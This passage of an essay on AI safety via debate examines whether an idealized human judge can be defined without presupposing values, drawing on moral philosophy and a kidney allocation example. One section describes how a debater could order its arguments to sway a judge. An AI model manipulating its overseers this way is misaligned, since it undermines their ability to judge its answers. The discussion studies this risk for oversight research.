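Some errors are easier to separate from values because they involve a false belief. The people who approved of the robot hand wrongly believed that it was grasping the object, so anyone who knows what they believed can work out what they wanted. In *Modeling Human Beliefs About AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré propose modelling what evaluators believe about an AI system's behaviour, so that a system can learn the right values even from mistaken feedback. They also work out when ambiguity would remain. This is progress on mistakes of fact, but it doesn't obviously help with the kidney, because the judge who reads the letter may believe nothing false about either patient.

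### Training the judge first

Irving raised a more practical version of the worry in the same 2019 interview. Debate relies on judging being easier than debating. If the judge had to reach human level before anyone could train the debaters, there would be a bootstrapping problem, because "first you must solve value alignment for training the judge" and only then use the judge to align the debaters. Irving hoped that judging would not be that difficult for many tasks, since checking whether one statement is consistent with the next is easier than carrying out a long chain of reasoning. He thought the concern was important and called it unresolved.

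Irving's worry is about how capable the trained judge must be, whereas the charge is about what it should be trained to say, so his hope could come true without answering the charge. A fairly simple model might check perfectly well whether a debater has contradicted themselves. But Alice can consistently say that the hospital should save as many years of life as it can, and Bob can consistently say that it should keep its promises to people who wait, so a judge who only checks for consistency has no way to choose between them.

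### A later exchange

A similar dispute took place in 2024 about using AI to help people supervise AI, an approach that includes debate. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues wrote in *Human-AI Complementarity: A Goal for Amplified Oversight* that people are "definitionally more accurate" than any AI on questions about human values. Charlie Steiner objected in a reply to the post that people give different answers in different contexts and sometimes disagree with their own answers when asked about them. He added that their conclusions can change with fairly arbitrary details, such as what they have been reading or how someone frames an argument. He also asked what to do about people who consider their snap judgements an important part of being human.

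Bridgers and colleagues answered that they hadn't meant that people are always right about their own values. They meant that an AI's action can't be in line with human values if no human would endorse it even under "the best case empirical conditions". They suggested that these conditions might include people from diverse cultures, time to deliberate, incentives to think carefully, and AI assistance to counter bias. Steiner still disagreed. He wanted AI systems to learn a notion of human values that is robust to people's inconsistencies, instead of trying to make people more accurate.

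I think both sides have part of the problem.

Bridgers and colleagues need someone to say which conditions are best, and that person will face the same choices as someone defining an idealized judge. Steiner's approach needs a test of whether the AI system has learned the right notion, and Bridgers and colleagues reply that any such test would need human input.

Bringing the value-specification problem back would matter less if researchers had solved it, but they still disagree about its basic terms. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, observe that technical proposals often aim at "human preferences" and leave the phrase's meaning to intuition. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, reports that philosophers increasingly doubt that a system follows people's values just by following their preferences.

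### How much of the problem returns?

The strength of the charge depends on how many questions the idealized judges would disagree about, and on how much someone would need to know about values to choose among them. The premises don't specify either.

The strongest version of the objection is that the whole value-specification problem returns, because defining the judge would take as much knowledge of values as writing the reward by hand. This is hard to defend for debate in general, though it may hold for some moral questions. It would be true only if reasonable idealizations disagreed about most of what people want from AI systems and no short list of assumptions could pick out the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann's conjecture lends this some support, since it implies that a sensible account of a person's values and errors contains a great deal of information that isn't in the person's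 behaviour. But a definition of the judge might not need to contain that whole account, because it can point to a person and describe a few changes without spelling out the person's values. Reasonable judges would also agree about many questions, such as how long expedited passport service takes.

A more moderate view is that the problem returns in an easier form. Researchers would still make a choice about values when they chose the conditions under which the judge thinks, but they wouldn't have to work out every answer. This is easier only if people can recognize good conditions without already knowing the verdict. Sometimes they can. Nearly everyone would agree that a judge shouldn't take bribes from a patient, whichever patient they favour, and that an applicant's name shouldn't affect an interview. A few such agreements must also settle most of the important cases, and a small mistake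 in the conditions must lead to only small mistakes in the answers. The kidney case casts doubt on both requirements, because people who agree about bribes can still disagree about letters, and that one disagreement reverses the verdict.

In the weakest form of the argument, only a small part of the value-specification problem returns. Idealized judges would agree about nearly everything, and debate could handle the questions they agree on while people set the rest aside. Irving seems to have hoped for something like this in 2019, with debate handling a broad class of tasks and people putting off questions such as what humanity should do in the long run. He said that part of the goal is to know which questions debate can safely answer.

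For this to work, debaters have to recognize which questions belong to the remainder. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that the ignorance is justified. They point out that everybody will notice if debaters plead ignorance so often that debate is useless, but perhaps nobody will notice if a debater confidently answers a question it should have declined and its opponent can't win by pointing this out.

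People can't put off every question about values, though. Even if the debaters conclude that nobody yet knows how to weigh years of life against years of waiting, the hospital still has to give the kidney to one of the two patients.

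## Can an ideal judge be defined without first saying what is good?

Moral philosophers were defining ideal judges long before anyone proposed AI safety via debate. Jason Kawall notes that others have found such theories in David Hume and Adam Smith. These philosophers usually aimed to explain what makes an action right, or a thing good for someone, by what people would approve of or want under better conditions. If a philosopher could describe those conditions without assuming any view of what is good, a researcher might do the same for the judge in debate. The charge would then fail at its fifth step, which claims that choosing among idealizations requires a view of which answers are right.

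Actual approval is a poor standard. *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006), a post on a philosophy blog, considers the view that something is wrong for a person if and only if that person disapproves of it. On this view, nobody could be mistaken about morality, so nobody could make moral progress, and thinking harder would be pointless. Actual wants have a similar problem. David Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and that the marriage would make her miserable.

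### Six definitions

John Rawls (1951) defined a class of competent moral judges in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, twenty years before he described reflective equilibrium. These judges need no more than normal intelligence and the general knowledge of an average intelligent person, but they must know the facts of the case. They must also be reasonable, meaning they follow the evidence, look for reasons on both sides, keep an open mind and try to allow for their own prejudices. They must understand the interests at stake, from experience or by imagination, and consider each as carefully as if it were their own.

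Rawls defined these judges by traits that experience connects with coming to know things, not by their verdicts or principles. He wanted to cite their agreement as a reason for accepting certain principles, which would be circular if he had picked the judges for holding those principles. He contrasted his approach with ideologies, which give authority to a particular race or class.

Intelligence and knowledge fit that description well, and a researcher could test for both without using a moral term. Equal care for everyone's interests is harder to treat as neutral. A parent who thinks their own child should come first would see equal care as a moral principle that Rawls had turned into a personality trait. Rawls himself called traits of this kind "virtues of moral insight". In *Rawls's Justification Model for Ethics*, Necip Fikri Alican (2017) argues that Rawls's results were more doctrinaire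 from the start than his method should have allowed.

Roderick Firth's ideal observer, from 1952, is further from any real person. Firth proposed that an act is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows every nonmoral fact and can picture all of them vividly. The observer is also disinterested and dispassionate, meaning without special concern or feelings for any particular person or thing, as well as consistent and otherwise normal. According to a summary hosted by the Swiss university EPFL, Firth limited the observer's knowledge to nonmoral facts because defining the observer as someone who knows the moral facts would make the theory circular.

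The word "normal" could make the definition circular again. If it just means similar to most people, it needs no moral terms, but in a society where most people enjoyed public executions, a normal observer might enjoy them too. If it means healthy or decent, someone first has to say what counts as healthy or decent.

"Dispassionate" raises a different difficulty. A psychologist could perhaps measure how strongly a judge feels, but people disagree about whether weaker feelings make a better judge. Nancy Rankin (2010), in *A Substantive Revision to Firth's Ideal Observer Theory*, argues that an ideal moral reaction must come from a passionate being, partly because passion moves people to act. The same disagreement arose over the judge who read the kidney patient's letter. A definition can therefore avoid moral words and still include a trait only because its author expected judges with that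 trait to give better verdicts.

Other philosophers started from a person's own desires. In 1979, Richard Brandt called a desire rational if it survives what he called cognitive psychotherapy. The person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at a suitable moment, and sees whether the desire remains. Brandt considered this process value-free. He could define relevance in factual terms too, since a fact is relevant if thinking about it would change the desire.

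Vividness is harder to define. A judge who keeps picturing a transplant in surgical detail may come to recoil from transplants, and one who keeps picturing the patient going home may come to favour them more. Neither has a false belief, so somebody has to decide how much attention each picture deserves. Adrian Piper, in *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, objects that Brandt's process separates psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones, rather than rational desires from irrational ones. The process mainly changes odd associations that people formed in childhood.

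Peter Railton's 1986 theory uses an adviser, who is a fully rational and fully informed version of the person being advised. According to Xuanpu Zhuang's summary in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* (2025), something is good for a person if this adviser would want the actual person to desire it. The adviser's desires for their own life don't matter, because someone who already knows everything wouldn't want the information that the actual person may need. Railton's example is a traveller called Lonnie, who feels ill and craves milk. A fully informed Lonnie would know that he was dehydrated, that milk would make him worse, and that he would be better off wanting clear liquids.

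This example requires no moral terms. "Fully rational" only means good at choosing means to one's ends, and the information is ordinary fact. But the theory is about what is good for one person. The 28-year-old and the 61-year-old who need the same kidney would each have an adviser, and presumably each adviser would want their own patient to get it. Railton's separate account of moral rightness counts everyone's interests equally, but it doesn't settle whether six years on the waiting list give a patient a stronger claim.

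*Dispositional theories of value* (Lewis 1999, first published in 1989) defines a value as something "we would be disposed, under ideal conditions, to value". Lewis admits that this definition is incomplete until someone says which conditions are ideal and who "we" are. His ideal condition is full imaginative acquaintance, which means having a completely accurate sense of what it would be like if the thing were real. The judge in the kidney case would have to imagine six years of dialysis and the decades a young person might live after a transplant, but wouldn't need to know every medical fact.

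Lewis says that his theory reduces facts about value to facts about psychology, so he is trying to do what, according to the charge, can't be done. The theory doesn't quite imply that other things would have been values if our dispositions had been different, but Lewis thinks it "comes too close for comfort".

Lewis's paper first appeared in *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), a symposium by Smith, Lewis and Johnston. Michael Smith's contribution led up to his 1994 book *The Moral Problem*, where he argues that people have reason to do what they would want themselves to do if they were fully rational. A fully rational person has the relevant true beliefs and no false ones, deliberates well, and has desires that fit together. Smith also wrote in the 1989 paper that despair, apathy and exhaustion would not interfere with a perfectly rational person's thinking.

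Calling someone rational evaluates them, though not morally, and it isn't obvious how much being rational requires. Smith discusses a challenge from Philippa Foot, who compared morality with etiquette. Under one old rule of etiquette, a letter written in the third person should get a reply in the third person. The rule applies even to people who don't care about it, yet nobody thinks breaking it is irrational. Foot asked why morality should be different. If it isn't, a fully rational person could understand that something is wrong and do it anyway. Smith calls the challenge considerable and accepts that he must answer it.

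### A cruel judge

Suppose a judge wants other people to suffer. This judge has no false beliefs and no conflicting desires, knows exactly what dialysis feels like, and has no favourites. In the kidney case, the judge works out which patient would suffer more without the transplant and gives the kidney to the other patient.

| Ideal judge | Does the cruel judge qualify? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
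| Rawls's competent judge | No | Competent judges must treat other people's interests as carefully as their own |
| Firth's ideal observer | Unclear | Whether "normal" excludes cruelty |
| Brandt's person after reflection | Possibly | Whether the desire for suffering survives vivid thought about it |
| Railton's adviser | Yes, but only on what is good for the judge personally | Nothing about facts or means rules out cruel ends |
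| Lewis's valuer | Unclear | Whether "we" includes people like this judge |
| Smith's fully rational self | Unclear | Whether being rational requires any concern for others |

It is hard to define an ideal judge without first saying what is good. If the definition mentions only facts, reasoning and imagination, a cruel judge may meet it, and whatever that judge approves of would then count as right. If the definition excludes the cruel judge, it probably does so through a requirement that someone added because they already thought cruelty was bad. The definition then can't explain why cruelty is bad, because it was written on that assumption.

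One way out would be to show that nobody could stay cruel after learning enough. This is plausible for an official who signs an order without picturing what it will do, but much less so for someone who enjoys suffering because of how it feels to the victim, since a more vivid picture gives this person more to enjoy. Brandt argued that people who had been through cognitive psychotherapy would choose to live under a utilitarian moral code. Piper argues in *Brandt's Instrumentalism* that this choice depends mainly on the person having been benevolent to begin with. If Piper is right, learning more will help kind people find better ways of being kind without necessarily making cruel people kind.

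Railton accepts that some people might be made in such a way that repulsive things are part of what is good for them. He would rather call those things morally wrong than deny that they could benefit anybody. This is reasonable in an account of one person's good, but it doesn't help someone who wants an idealized judge's verdict to define the right answer to every question, because they have no separate account of moral wrongness.

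The remaining option is to require kindness openly, as the title of Michael Campbell's 2018 dissertation, *The Benevolent Ideal Observer Theory*, suggests. The requirement can still be worded factually. "Does not want anyone to suffer for its own sake" describes a desire that a psychologist could in principle check for. The moral assumption is in the reason for adding the requirement. That reason is circular, because the observer has to be benevolent on the grounds that cruelty is wrong, and cruelty is wrong on the grounds that a benevolent observer disapproves of it.

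Still, that is only one assumption, and nearly everyone shares it. But it wouldn't help with the kidney case, where the two judges who disagree may be equally kind.

### What entitles anyone to correct people's attitudes?

David Enoch's *Why Idealize?* (2005) raises a more general objection that doesn't depend on cruelty. Its main target is subjectivism, here the view that things are good for people because people want them. Enoch asks why subjectivists should correct people's desires if those desires make things good, rather than merely tracking what is good. Sobel reconstructs the argument in detail before replying to it.

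Enoch compares desires to a watch. Repairing a watch so that it shows the right time makes sense because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, the watch would always be right, and nobody would have that reason to repair it. Similarly, improving a person's desires makes sense if they are a means of finding out what is good. But if the desires make things good, it seems they can't be mistaken.

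The subjectivist could answer that idealized desires give more plausible results, since actual desires would recommend the doomed marriage. Enoch grants for the sake of argument that the results are right, but says a theory needs some further reason for its corrections, because otherwise its author has just adjusted it to give the answers they wanted. He also considers Lewis's argument that people already trust their desires more when they have a clear idea of what they are choosing. Enoch replies that people do this because they believe, perhaps mistakenly, that values exist independently of them and that a clear idea helps detect those values.

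Enoch concedes that his arguments don't refute a theory on which the ordinary idea of value is confused and idealized desire is offered as a replacement that keeps most of what people care about. Sobel points out that Lewis, Brandt and Railton all offered their theories in roughly this spirit.

Sobel replies that information makes a desire more genuinely a desire for its object. The woman who wants to marry her sweetheart wants a happy marriage, but this marriage would not be happy. Facts about what the marriage would be like are not facts about value. Correcting her picture of it lets her desire respond to the actual marriage, and her desire still determines whether that marriage is good for her.

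He illustrates this with a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers clean the person's palate between flavours, make sure the person is equally hungry each time, and vary the order in case a trace of toothpaste spoils the first flavour. They can also run the test without anyone knowing which flavour is which. None of these precautions requires a view about which flavour the person ought to prefer. They help the person find out what each flavour is like, and the person's own liking then determines the result.

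Sobel also doubts that the philosophers who idealized desires chose their corrections to get the answers they wanted. Critics often complain that nobody could know what a fully informed person would want, and someone trying to rig the result would be unlikely to choose a judge whose verdicts are so hard to predict.

Enoch and Sobel also disagree about where a subjectivist should start. Enoch thinks it should be with people's actual desires, because subjectivists want a person's good to be something that engages that person and isn't imposed from outside. Sobel answers that people don't feel alienated from a flavour just because they haven't tried it yet. Visitors to a town ask locals which restaurants are good, and it would be strange to refuse to ask because the desires they formed after hearing the answer would be foreign to them. The philosopher Dale Dorsey thinks that both critics and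 defenders of idealization have gone wrong by failing to see that it can play very different roles.

I find Sobel's reply convincing for the cases he discusses. It gives a reason to choose one set of conditions over another without first deciding what the verdict should be, which Enoch said a subjectivist couldn't do. For debate, it would justify showing the kidney judge the survival figures and helping them imagine life on dialysis.

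Sobel's argument justifies much less idealization than Irving and Askell need, because they want to remove bias as well as ignorance. Suppose an employer knows everything about two equally good applicants, has a perfectly accurate idea of what working with each would be like, and still prefers the white one. This preference is based on an accurate idea of the applicants, so Sobel's argument gives no reason to correct it, or to correct the cruel judge who knows exactly what suffering is like and wants more of it. Sobel limits his argument to what is good for the person who has the desires, and grants that subjectivism is more contentious outside matters of taste.

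It may even be impossible to give someone a perfectly accurate picture of their options. In earlier work, Sobel asked how anyone could compare all of their possible first kisses. Someone who has already experienced several kisses can't experience another as a first kiss.

### Defining goodness and finding it

In 1951, Rawls described competent judges as the people "most likely to make correct decisions", which implies that they can be wrong. He looked for principles that would reproduce their verdicts on ordinary disputes, but, as in reflective equilibrium, a convincing principle could lead people to reject some of those verdicts. Rawls used the judges as a source of evidence about what is right and wasn't trying to say what makes an action right, whereas Firth held that an ideal observer's reaction is what makes it right.

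Circularity is much more damaging to Firth's project than to Rawls's. Suppose a philosopher says that right actions are those an ideal judge would approve of, and that an ideal judge is one who approves of right actions. Both statements might be true, but someone who didn't know which actions were right would learn nothing from them. Replacing "approves of right actions" with a list of traits doesn't help if the traits were chosen only because people who have them approve of right actions.

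Someone who only wants a judge worth following can choose one using what they already know about right and wrong, just as a hospital hires a radiologist who has correctly read scans with known diagnoses. The hospital treats the radiologist's record in known cases as evidence about new ones, without claiming that a tumour exists because the radiologist sees it. Similarly, a researcher could reject any judge who takes bribes, enjoys suffering or changes a verdict because of the name on a résumé, and treat the remaining judges as fairly reliable. This uses moral beliefs, but only ones that the researcher already holds with confidence.

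The definition would still be circular if it selected judges for their values. If the researcher chose a judge for preferring to save years of life, the judge's verdict for the younger kidney patient would not be evidence that years of life matter most. To avoid this circularity, Rawls refused to define competent judges by their principles.

Irving and Askell's proposal has elements of both projects. The idealized person's verdict settles whether an AI system is aligned, as it would in a definition. But Irving and Askell aren't trying to explain what goodness is, so they can choose the person's traits for practical reasons. A proponent of debate could instead claim only that an idealized judge would usually be right. The circularity objection would then be much weaker, but the proponent could no longer settle a disputed answer just by appealing to the definition.

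It would also be harder to know how far to trust the judge. A hospital can check a radiologist's reading of even a difficult scan against a biopsy. People tend to be confident only about the easy moral questions, and the choice between the two kidney patients isn't easy.

Rawls avoided relying on his judges in cases like this. He preferred to consult them on problems that weren't especially difficult, and if they disagreed, he wouldn't count any of their verdicts as evidence. He hoped that principles drawn from the easier cases would settle the harder ones. One principle he proposed ranks people's claims to a good by how much they need it, and when claims to something indivisible are equal, he suggested drawing cards. The older patient's six years of waiting don't seem to count as a need for a kidney, so under this principle they wouldn't strengthen that patient's claim. Someone who thinks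 of the waiting list as a promise would say the principle leaves that promise out.

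## Would reflection lead to a single verdict?

Rawls could set aside any case on which his competent judges disagreed, because he was only collecting evidence. Someone who uses the idealized judge's verdict to define the right answer can't do that, because if reflection can end in two different verdicts, the definition gives either two right answers or none.

Reflection could fail to lead to a single verdict in three ways. One person could reach different verdicts depending on which arguments they heard first. Versions of that person idealized in different ways could disagree. And different people could disagree even after being idealized.

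### Two arguments in two orders

Arguments about values often include reasons to distrust other arguments. *The Human-AI Reflective Equilibrium*, an essay that applies Rawls's method to AI, uses the trolley problem as an example. Most people would divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but they wouldn't push a man into its path to save five. They could defend the difference with a rule against using a person merely as a means.

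A critic might answer that people invent this rule afterwards to justify an evolved dislike of harming somebody at close range. But the wish to save the greater number may have an equally unflattering origin, as a way of getting help in return. The critic could add that brain scans link the refusal to push with emotional parts of the brain, and somebody else could reply that emotions are sometimes good guides. Each of these arguments makes the listener trust something less, so their order can matter.

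The same thing could happen in the kidney case. Alice argues that the younger patient would gain decades of life. She adds that sympathy for people in a queue is an old instinct for repaying favours, and a poor guide to who should get an organ. Bob argues that the hospital made a kind of promise to the people on its list. He adds that people overrate whatever they see figures for, such as years of life. Anyone who accepts one of these arguments has a reason to discount the other.

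For example, a judge might give an argument three points if they hear it first, but only one if they have already accepted its rival.

| Argument the judge hears first | Points for the younger patient | Points for the older patient | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's | 3 | 1 | Younger |
| Bob's | 1 | 3 | Older |

The judge has the same facts and the same two arguments in both rows, and more time may not make the verdicts agree. Suppose an argument needs at least two points before it can make the judge distrust its rival. A judge who heard Alice first and now reviews everything will find that Bob's argument, with one point, is too weak to cast doubt on hers, and will confirm the verdict. A judge who heard Bob first will confirm the opposite verdict in the same way. Both are in reflective equilibrium, because nothing either of them believes gives them a reason to change.

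A more careful judge might consider both arguments at once. Each starts with three points, so each discredits the other and both fall to one. With one point, neither can discredit the other, so both return to three. The judge can repeat this forever, and the two patients have equal totals at every step. Averaging the two rows of the table also produces a tie, so in this example neither way of removing the effect of the order gives a verdict.

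Order decides the result only when the arguments are close or the discounting is strong. If Alice's argument had been worth six points on its own and four after Bob's, she would have won in either order. Nobody knows how many questions about values have answers that depend on order, but the professional philosophers' judgements changed with the order of the cases, which is a reason not to assume there are few. The number of possible orders also grows quickly, and a judge could hear ten arguments in 3,628,800 different orders.

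### What a debater could do with the order

With the judge in the table, the debater who speaks first can win by naming either patient. If Alice goes first, she could name the younger patient and open with her own argument, or name the older patient and open with Bob's. Training would teach her to open with the argument that fits her answer, but it wouldn't give her a reason to prefer one patient. The trained system's answer might depend on which patient it happened to name more often early in training.

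Researchers could remove the first speaker's advantage by having both debaters write their opening arguments without seeing each other's, then showing each order to half of the judges. If all the judges were like the one in the table, their verdicts would split evenly. This would be fair to the debaters, but the hospital still wouldn't know who should get the kidney.

A debater also controls the order of points within a speech. Alice could warn the judge about the instinct to repay favours before Bob explains what the hospital promised, so that the judge already distrusts his argument when he makes it. She could also lead the judge to an unwelcome conclusion in small steps, each of which seems acceptable only after the one before.

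Bob can tell the judge, "You would have chosen the other patient if I had spoken first," and the judge can test this by asking a colleague to read the arguments in reverse order. This is an advantage of debate over a single adviser, who would have little reason to mention the order. But if Bob is right, his warning should only make the judge less confident. It isn't a reason to choose the older patient, because Alice could have given the same warning if Bob had spoken first.

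### Can one person compare every life they might lead?

The order would stop mattering if the idealized person could take in everything at once, but two papers from the mid-1990s question whether anyone could. Sobel's *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) called it "unworkable" to define a person's good by what they would prefer if fully informed. Sobel later defended a more modest kind of idealization against Enoch.

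A fully informed person would have to compare all the lives they could lead. Reading about those lives wouldn't be enough, because some experiences can't be described to someone who hasn't had them. So the person would have to experience each life, or something very like it. Sobel considered two ways of doing this.

In one version of the idealization, a person lives each life in turn and remembers them all. But the memories would change the later lives. One of Sobel's examples is the life of an Amish person who doesn't know what the rest of society offers. Someone who remembers living in a city can't find out what the Amish person's life is like from the inside.

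In the other, the person forgets each life before starting the next, and gets all the memories back at the end. The person comes to every life fresh, but forms a different opinion in each one about what matters, and finally needs a way to choose among these opinions. *Against utilitarianism*, a summary of Sobel's argument by the writer Gwern, mentions two stranger possibilities Sobel raised. The difficulty of the choice might drive the person mad, or the person might find their ordinary self so pathetic that they wished it dead.

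Connie Rosati made a related argument in 1995, which Norlin (1995) explains in a review. Rosati thought that comparing lives is very different from comparing flavours of ice cream. Someone who picks licorice over peach keeps the same tastes, but someone choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of "resolute obtuseness" is also choosing whether to develop certain feelings or stifle them. Most people have to be a certain sort of person already to appreciate either life fully. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to be so adaptable that they had no personality of their own left to prefer one.

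Rosati also argued that such an adviser might have no authority even if one could exist. For example, the adviser has to empathize with people to grasp how much it hurts them when a friend freely points out their faults. The person being advised may lack that empathy and so may not care what an empathetic adviser wants, just as someone who hates chocolate doesn't have to order chocolate pie because an imaginary version of them loves it.

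In the kidney case, the judge would have to appreciate what six years of waiting does to a person, including how it changes what they care about. The judge would also have to appreciate what it is like to be 28 and expect to live for decades. A judge who had fully taken on both points of view might have no third one from which to weigh them.

These arguments may hold the adviser to too high a standard. Norlin points out that Rosati shows only that imagining such an adviser leads to difficult problems, not that the adviser is impossible. Rosati's arguments also don't affect more modest theories, such as one based on what a person would want if they knew as much as they could. Gwern similarly points out that Sobel's argument assumes the adviser must never make a mistake. An adviser who can make mistakes can also work with incomplete information and occasionally contradict themselves.

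Gwern describes two theses from 2006 that take up the same problem. Stephen Campbell proposes comparing lives two at a time, with a points system to handle ties and circular preferences. He thinks the ranking should be accurate but needn't be perfectly precise. Anton Tupa argues that a judge can assess a life without adopting the point of view of the person living it.

These replies are harder to use if the judge's verdict defines the right answer, because then there is no separate standard by which the verdict could be wrong. Under the more modest theories, someone also has to set a limit on how much a person can know, and the verdict could change depending on which reasonable limit they choose.

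Irving and Askell's idealized person has access to all the world's knowledge, which isn't quite the same as having lived every life. That knowledge could be enough to settle a question about passports or medical malpractice without raising Sobel's problem. The problem returns when the answer depends on what it is like to be somebody else, as it may in the kidney case.

### Choosing among idealized selves

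If a person could become several different idealized judges, something has to determine which one counts. A few things might do this, but critics of idealization have found problems with each.

The facts can rule out a judge who has the wrong survival figures for the kidney, but they can't settle how to weigh years of life against years of waiting. Philosophers who agree with Hume that no one can work out what to want from facts alone should expect this. If some of the facts don't settle what matters, there is no obvious reason why all of them would.

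Another candidate is the person's own present view about how they should reflect. A judge might admire calm people and want the calm version of themselves to decide. But people are often as divided about how to reflect as about the original question. The judge may want to be calmer after losing an argument and more compassionate after visiting a dialysis ward. A preference about how to reflect can also be a mistake. If the judge finds out that the calm version would feel nothing for either patient, they may reasonably decide that they had valued calm too highly. It isn't clear why the preference for calm should take priority over the concern for the patients rather than the reverse.

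The idealized judges could instead make the choice themselves, but each would probably approve of whatever process produced it. A judge who spent a year talking to transplant surgeons will tend to think surgeons are the people to ask, while one who spent it with people on the waiting list will tend to think nobody understands the list without having been on it. Almost any process could pass this test, even brainwashing, since a victim may be sincerely grateful for it. A panel of further idealized judges could check each step, but then someone would have to check the panel.

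One response is that reflection can tell people what they would come to believe under various conditions, but they still have to decide for themselves which of their possible selves to trust. This fits Irving's remark that he would refuse to lock in humanity's present values even if reflective equilibrium recommended it. The refusal would be an error if his idealized self had absolute authority, but if that self is only an adviser, he can take the recommendation as a sign that the reflection went wrong.

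People can reasonably make this kind of choice about their own lives, but in debate, researchers would make it for the judge and for everyone affected by the judge's verdicts.

### People who start from different places

Even if each person had exactly one end point, these might differ. In *Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?* (2010), the philosophers Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath imagine someone whose considered judgements include a duty to occasionally kill people at random. The person follows Rawls's method perfectly. Because they are very confident of this duty, they adjust their other beliefs to fit it. Kelly and McGrath think the person's final view is unreasonable even though it is in reflective equilibrium.

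A defender of the method could allow only reasonable starting judgements, but a reasonable result would then come mostly from those judgements rather than from the method, and somebody would have to decide which ones are reasonable.

The defender can also point out that Rawls excluded judgements people make while frightened or upset. Random killing would frighten nearly everyone, so a society that practised it would have trouble using the method. Anyone who thinks people ought to use the method therefore has a reason to reject the killing. This is a clever answer to that example, but it wouldn't exclude a rule that quietly harmed a few people while leaving everybody else calm enough to reflect.

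Less extreme people can disagree too. One person may have grown up thinking that a place in a queue is a promise, and another that a queue just keeps order until someone with a better claim arrives. Both can be kind and well informed, and each can make their principles and judgements fit together without giving up their original view.

Irving and Askell accept that such disagreements would last, and in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* they doubt that any learned model of human values will apply everywhere. They roughly define human values as whatever causes people to choose one option over another, "suitably corrected by reflection", with differences between groups taken into account.

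They also believe it makes sense to speak of a right answer even when a person can't provide it. These views are compatible if the right answer can vary from one community to another, as it does in their trust game. But the two patients who need the one kidney may come from communities with different views about queues, so an answer that varies by community may not settle who should get it.

### Reasons to expect agreement

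Some philosophers are more hopeful. In *The Moral Problem*, Michael Smith argued that fully rational people would end up wanting the same things in the same circumstances. His evidence was partly historical, since moral argument has already brought people to agree on questions that once divided them, such as slavery. Sobel disputed the prediction in a 1999 paper, *Do the Desires of Rational Agents Converge?*

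Arguments helped to end slavery, but so did wars, laws and economic change, and it is hard to tell how much of today's agreement about slavery came from reflection. People who agree about slavery still disagree about taxes, abortion and the treatment of animals. But the case of slavery shows that deep disagreements can end, so today's disagreement about kidneys is weak evidence that people's idealized selves would disagree.

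*The Human-AI Reflective Equilibrium* argues that some virtues, such as honesty, are fairly stable across cultures, while others, such as faith, vary widely. Many people in the West now admire tolerance, which would have seemed a vice there a hundred years ago. The essay advises against relying on moral convergence to align AI. It expresses the hope that the people who train AI systems will instead align them with a more coherent version of their own morality, and that many different systems will then watch and cooperate with one another. It also recommends debate, because arguing back and forth resembles the way people look for reflective equilibrium. This plan can work without convergence, but it leaves the choice of values to whoever trains each system.

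There is also an argument for acting as if everyone will converge. If reflection leads everyone to the same answer, people who reflect will find it. If it doesn't, no answer is better than any other, so they have lost nothing by reflecting. This argument is more persuasive to someone who has no idea how to allocate kidneys than to someone who is already sure that the hospital must keep its promises, because reflection could lead the second person to conclude that the hospital may break them.

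### Verdicts that every judge shares

Idealized judges can be useful even if they disagree about some things. A researcher could rank one option above another only when every reasonable idealization does, and leave other pairs unranked.

A third patient might be 61 and have the same medical prospects as the older patient, but have waited only one year. The 28-year-old has waited just as long as this patient and would gain more years of life. The older patient would gain the same number of years as this patient and has waited longer. So no judge who cares about both years and waiting, in whatever proportion, would choose the third patient. The hospital can rule that patient out even though the judges still disagree about the other two.

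Leaving those two patients unranked is different from calling their claims equal. If their claims were equal, any small advantage would break the tie. But if the older patient had waited one month longer, the judge who cares mainly about years of life would still choose the younger patient, and the judge who cares mainly about waiting time would still choose the older one.

A ranking with gaps may be the best anyone can expect. One commenter on *Against utilitarianism* compares defining well-being to defining baldness. A good definition of baldness shouldn't draw a sharp line between two heads that differ by one hair, and a good account of someone's well-being may leave some lives unranked. The commenter thinks Sobel went wrong by demanding an exact value for every life. The comparison is a good reply to the claim that idealized judges are useless, since people can call someone bald without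 knowing exactly where baldness begins.

How much the ranking covers depends on which judges count as reasonable. If the researcher admits the cruel judge, even the agreement about the third patient may disappear, because the cruel judge gives the kidney to whoever would suffer less without it. If the researcher admits only judges who care mainly about years of life, nearly every case has an answer, but the researcher determined that answer by excluding the other judges. Narrowing the group settles more questions but requires more decisions about values before any debate begins.

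Irving and Askell would allow a debate to end in a tie, so the judge could reward both debaters equally when reasonable judges disagree. But if naming the younger patient and naming the older one always earn the same reward, training doesn't favour either answer. A system that has to name one will choose on some other basis, such as a pattern in its earlier training text. Researchers could instead reward the system for saying that the question is open, but then they would have to decide how much disagreement makes a question open.

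This changes the charge, because its fifth step assumes that choosing an idealization requires a view about which answers are right. If reflection doesn't lead to a single verdict, there may be no uniquely right answer for the researchers to know, and no amount of study would tell them which judge to pick. They would still have to pick one, or a rule for combining several, and whatever they trained on would then include a choice that reflection hadn't settled. A handwritten reward formula would include such a choice too, so this isn't a special weakness of debate, but using debate doesn't remove the need to choose.

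Even tossing a coin to choose between the two patients would be a choice about values. The judge who counts years of life would object that a toss loses decades of life half the time, and the judge who sees the list as a promise would object that it breaks the promise just as often.

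## Can a procedure take the place of a definition?

People can agree on a procedure without agreeing on what its result should be. Two children who disagree about how to divide a cake may both accept that one cuts and the other chooses. The first reply to the charge is that values can be handled the same way. A researcher names a process of deliberation and makes its output the target for AI systems, so nobody has to list values or decide in advance which kidney patient has the better claim.

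### Pointing at values instead of describing them

The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this approach indirect normativity. The EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* describes it as specifying an AI system's values by reference to something else, such as what a rational agent would value under idealized conditions. Coherent extrapolated volition is one example.

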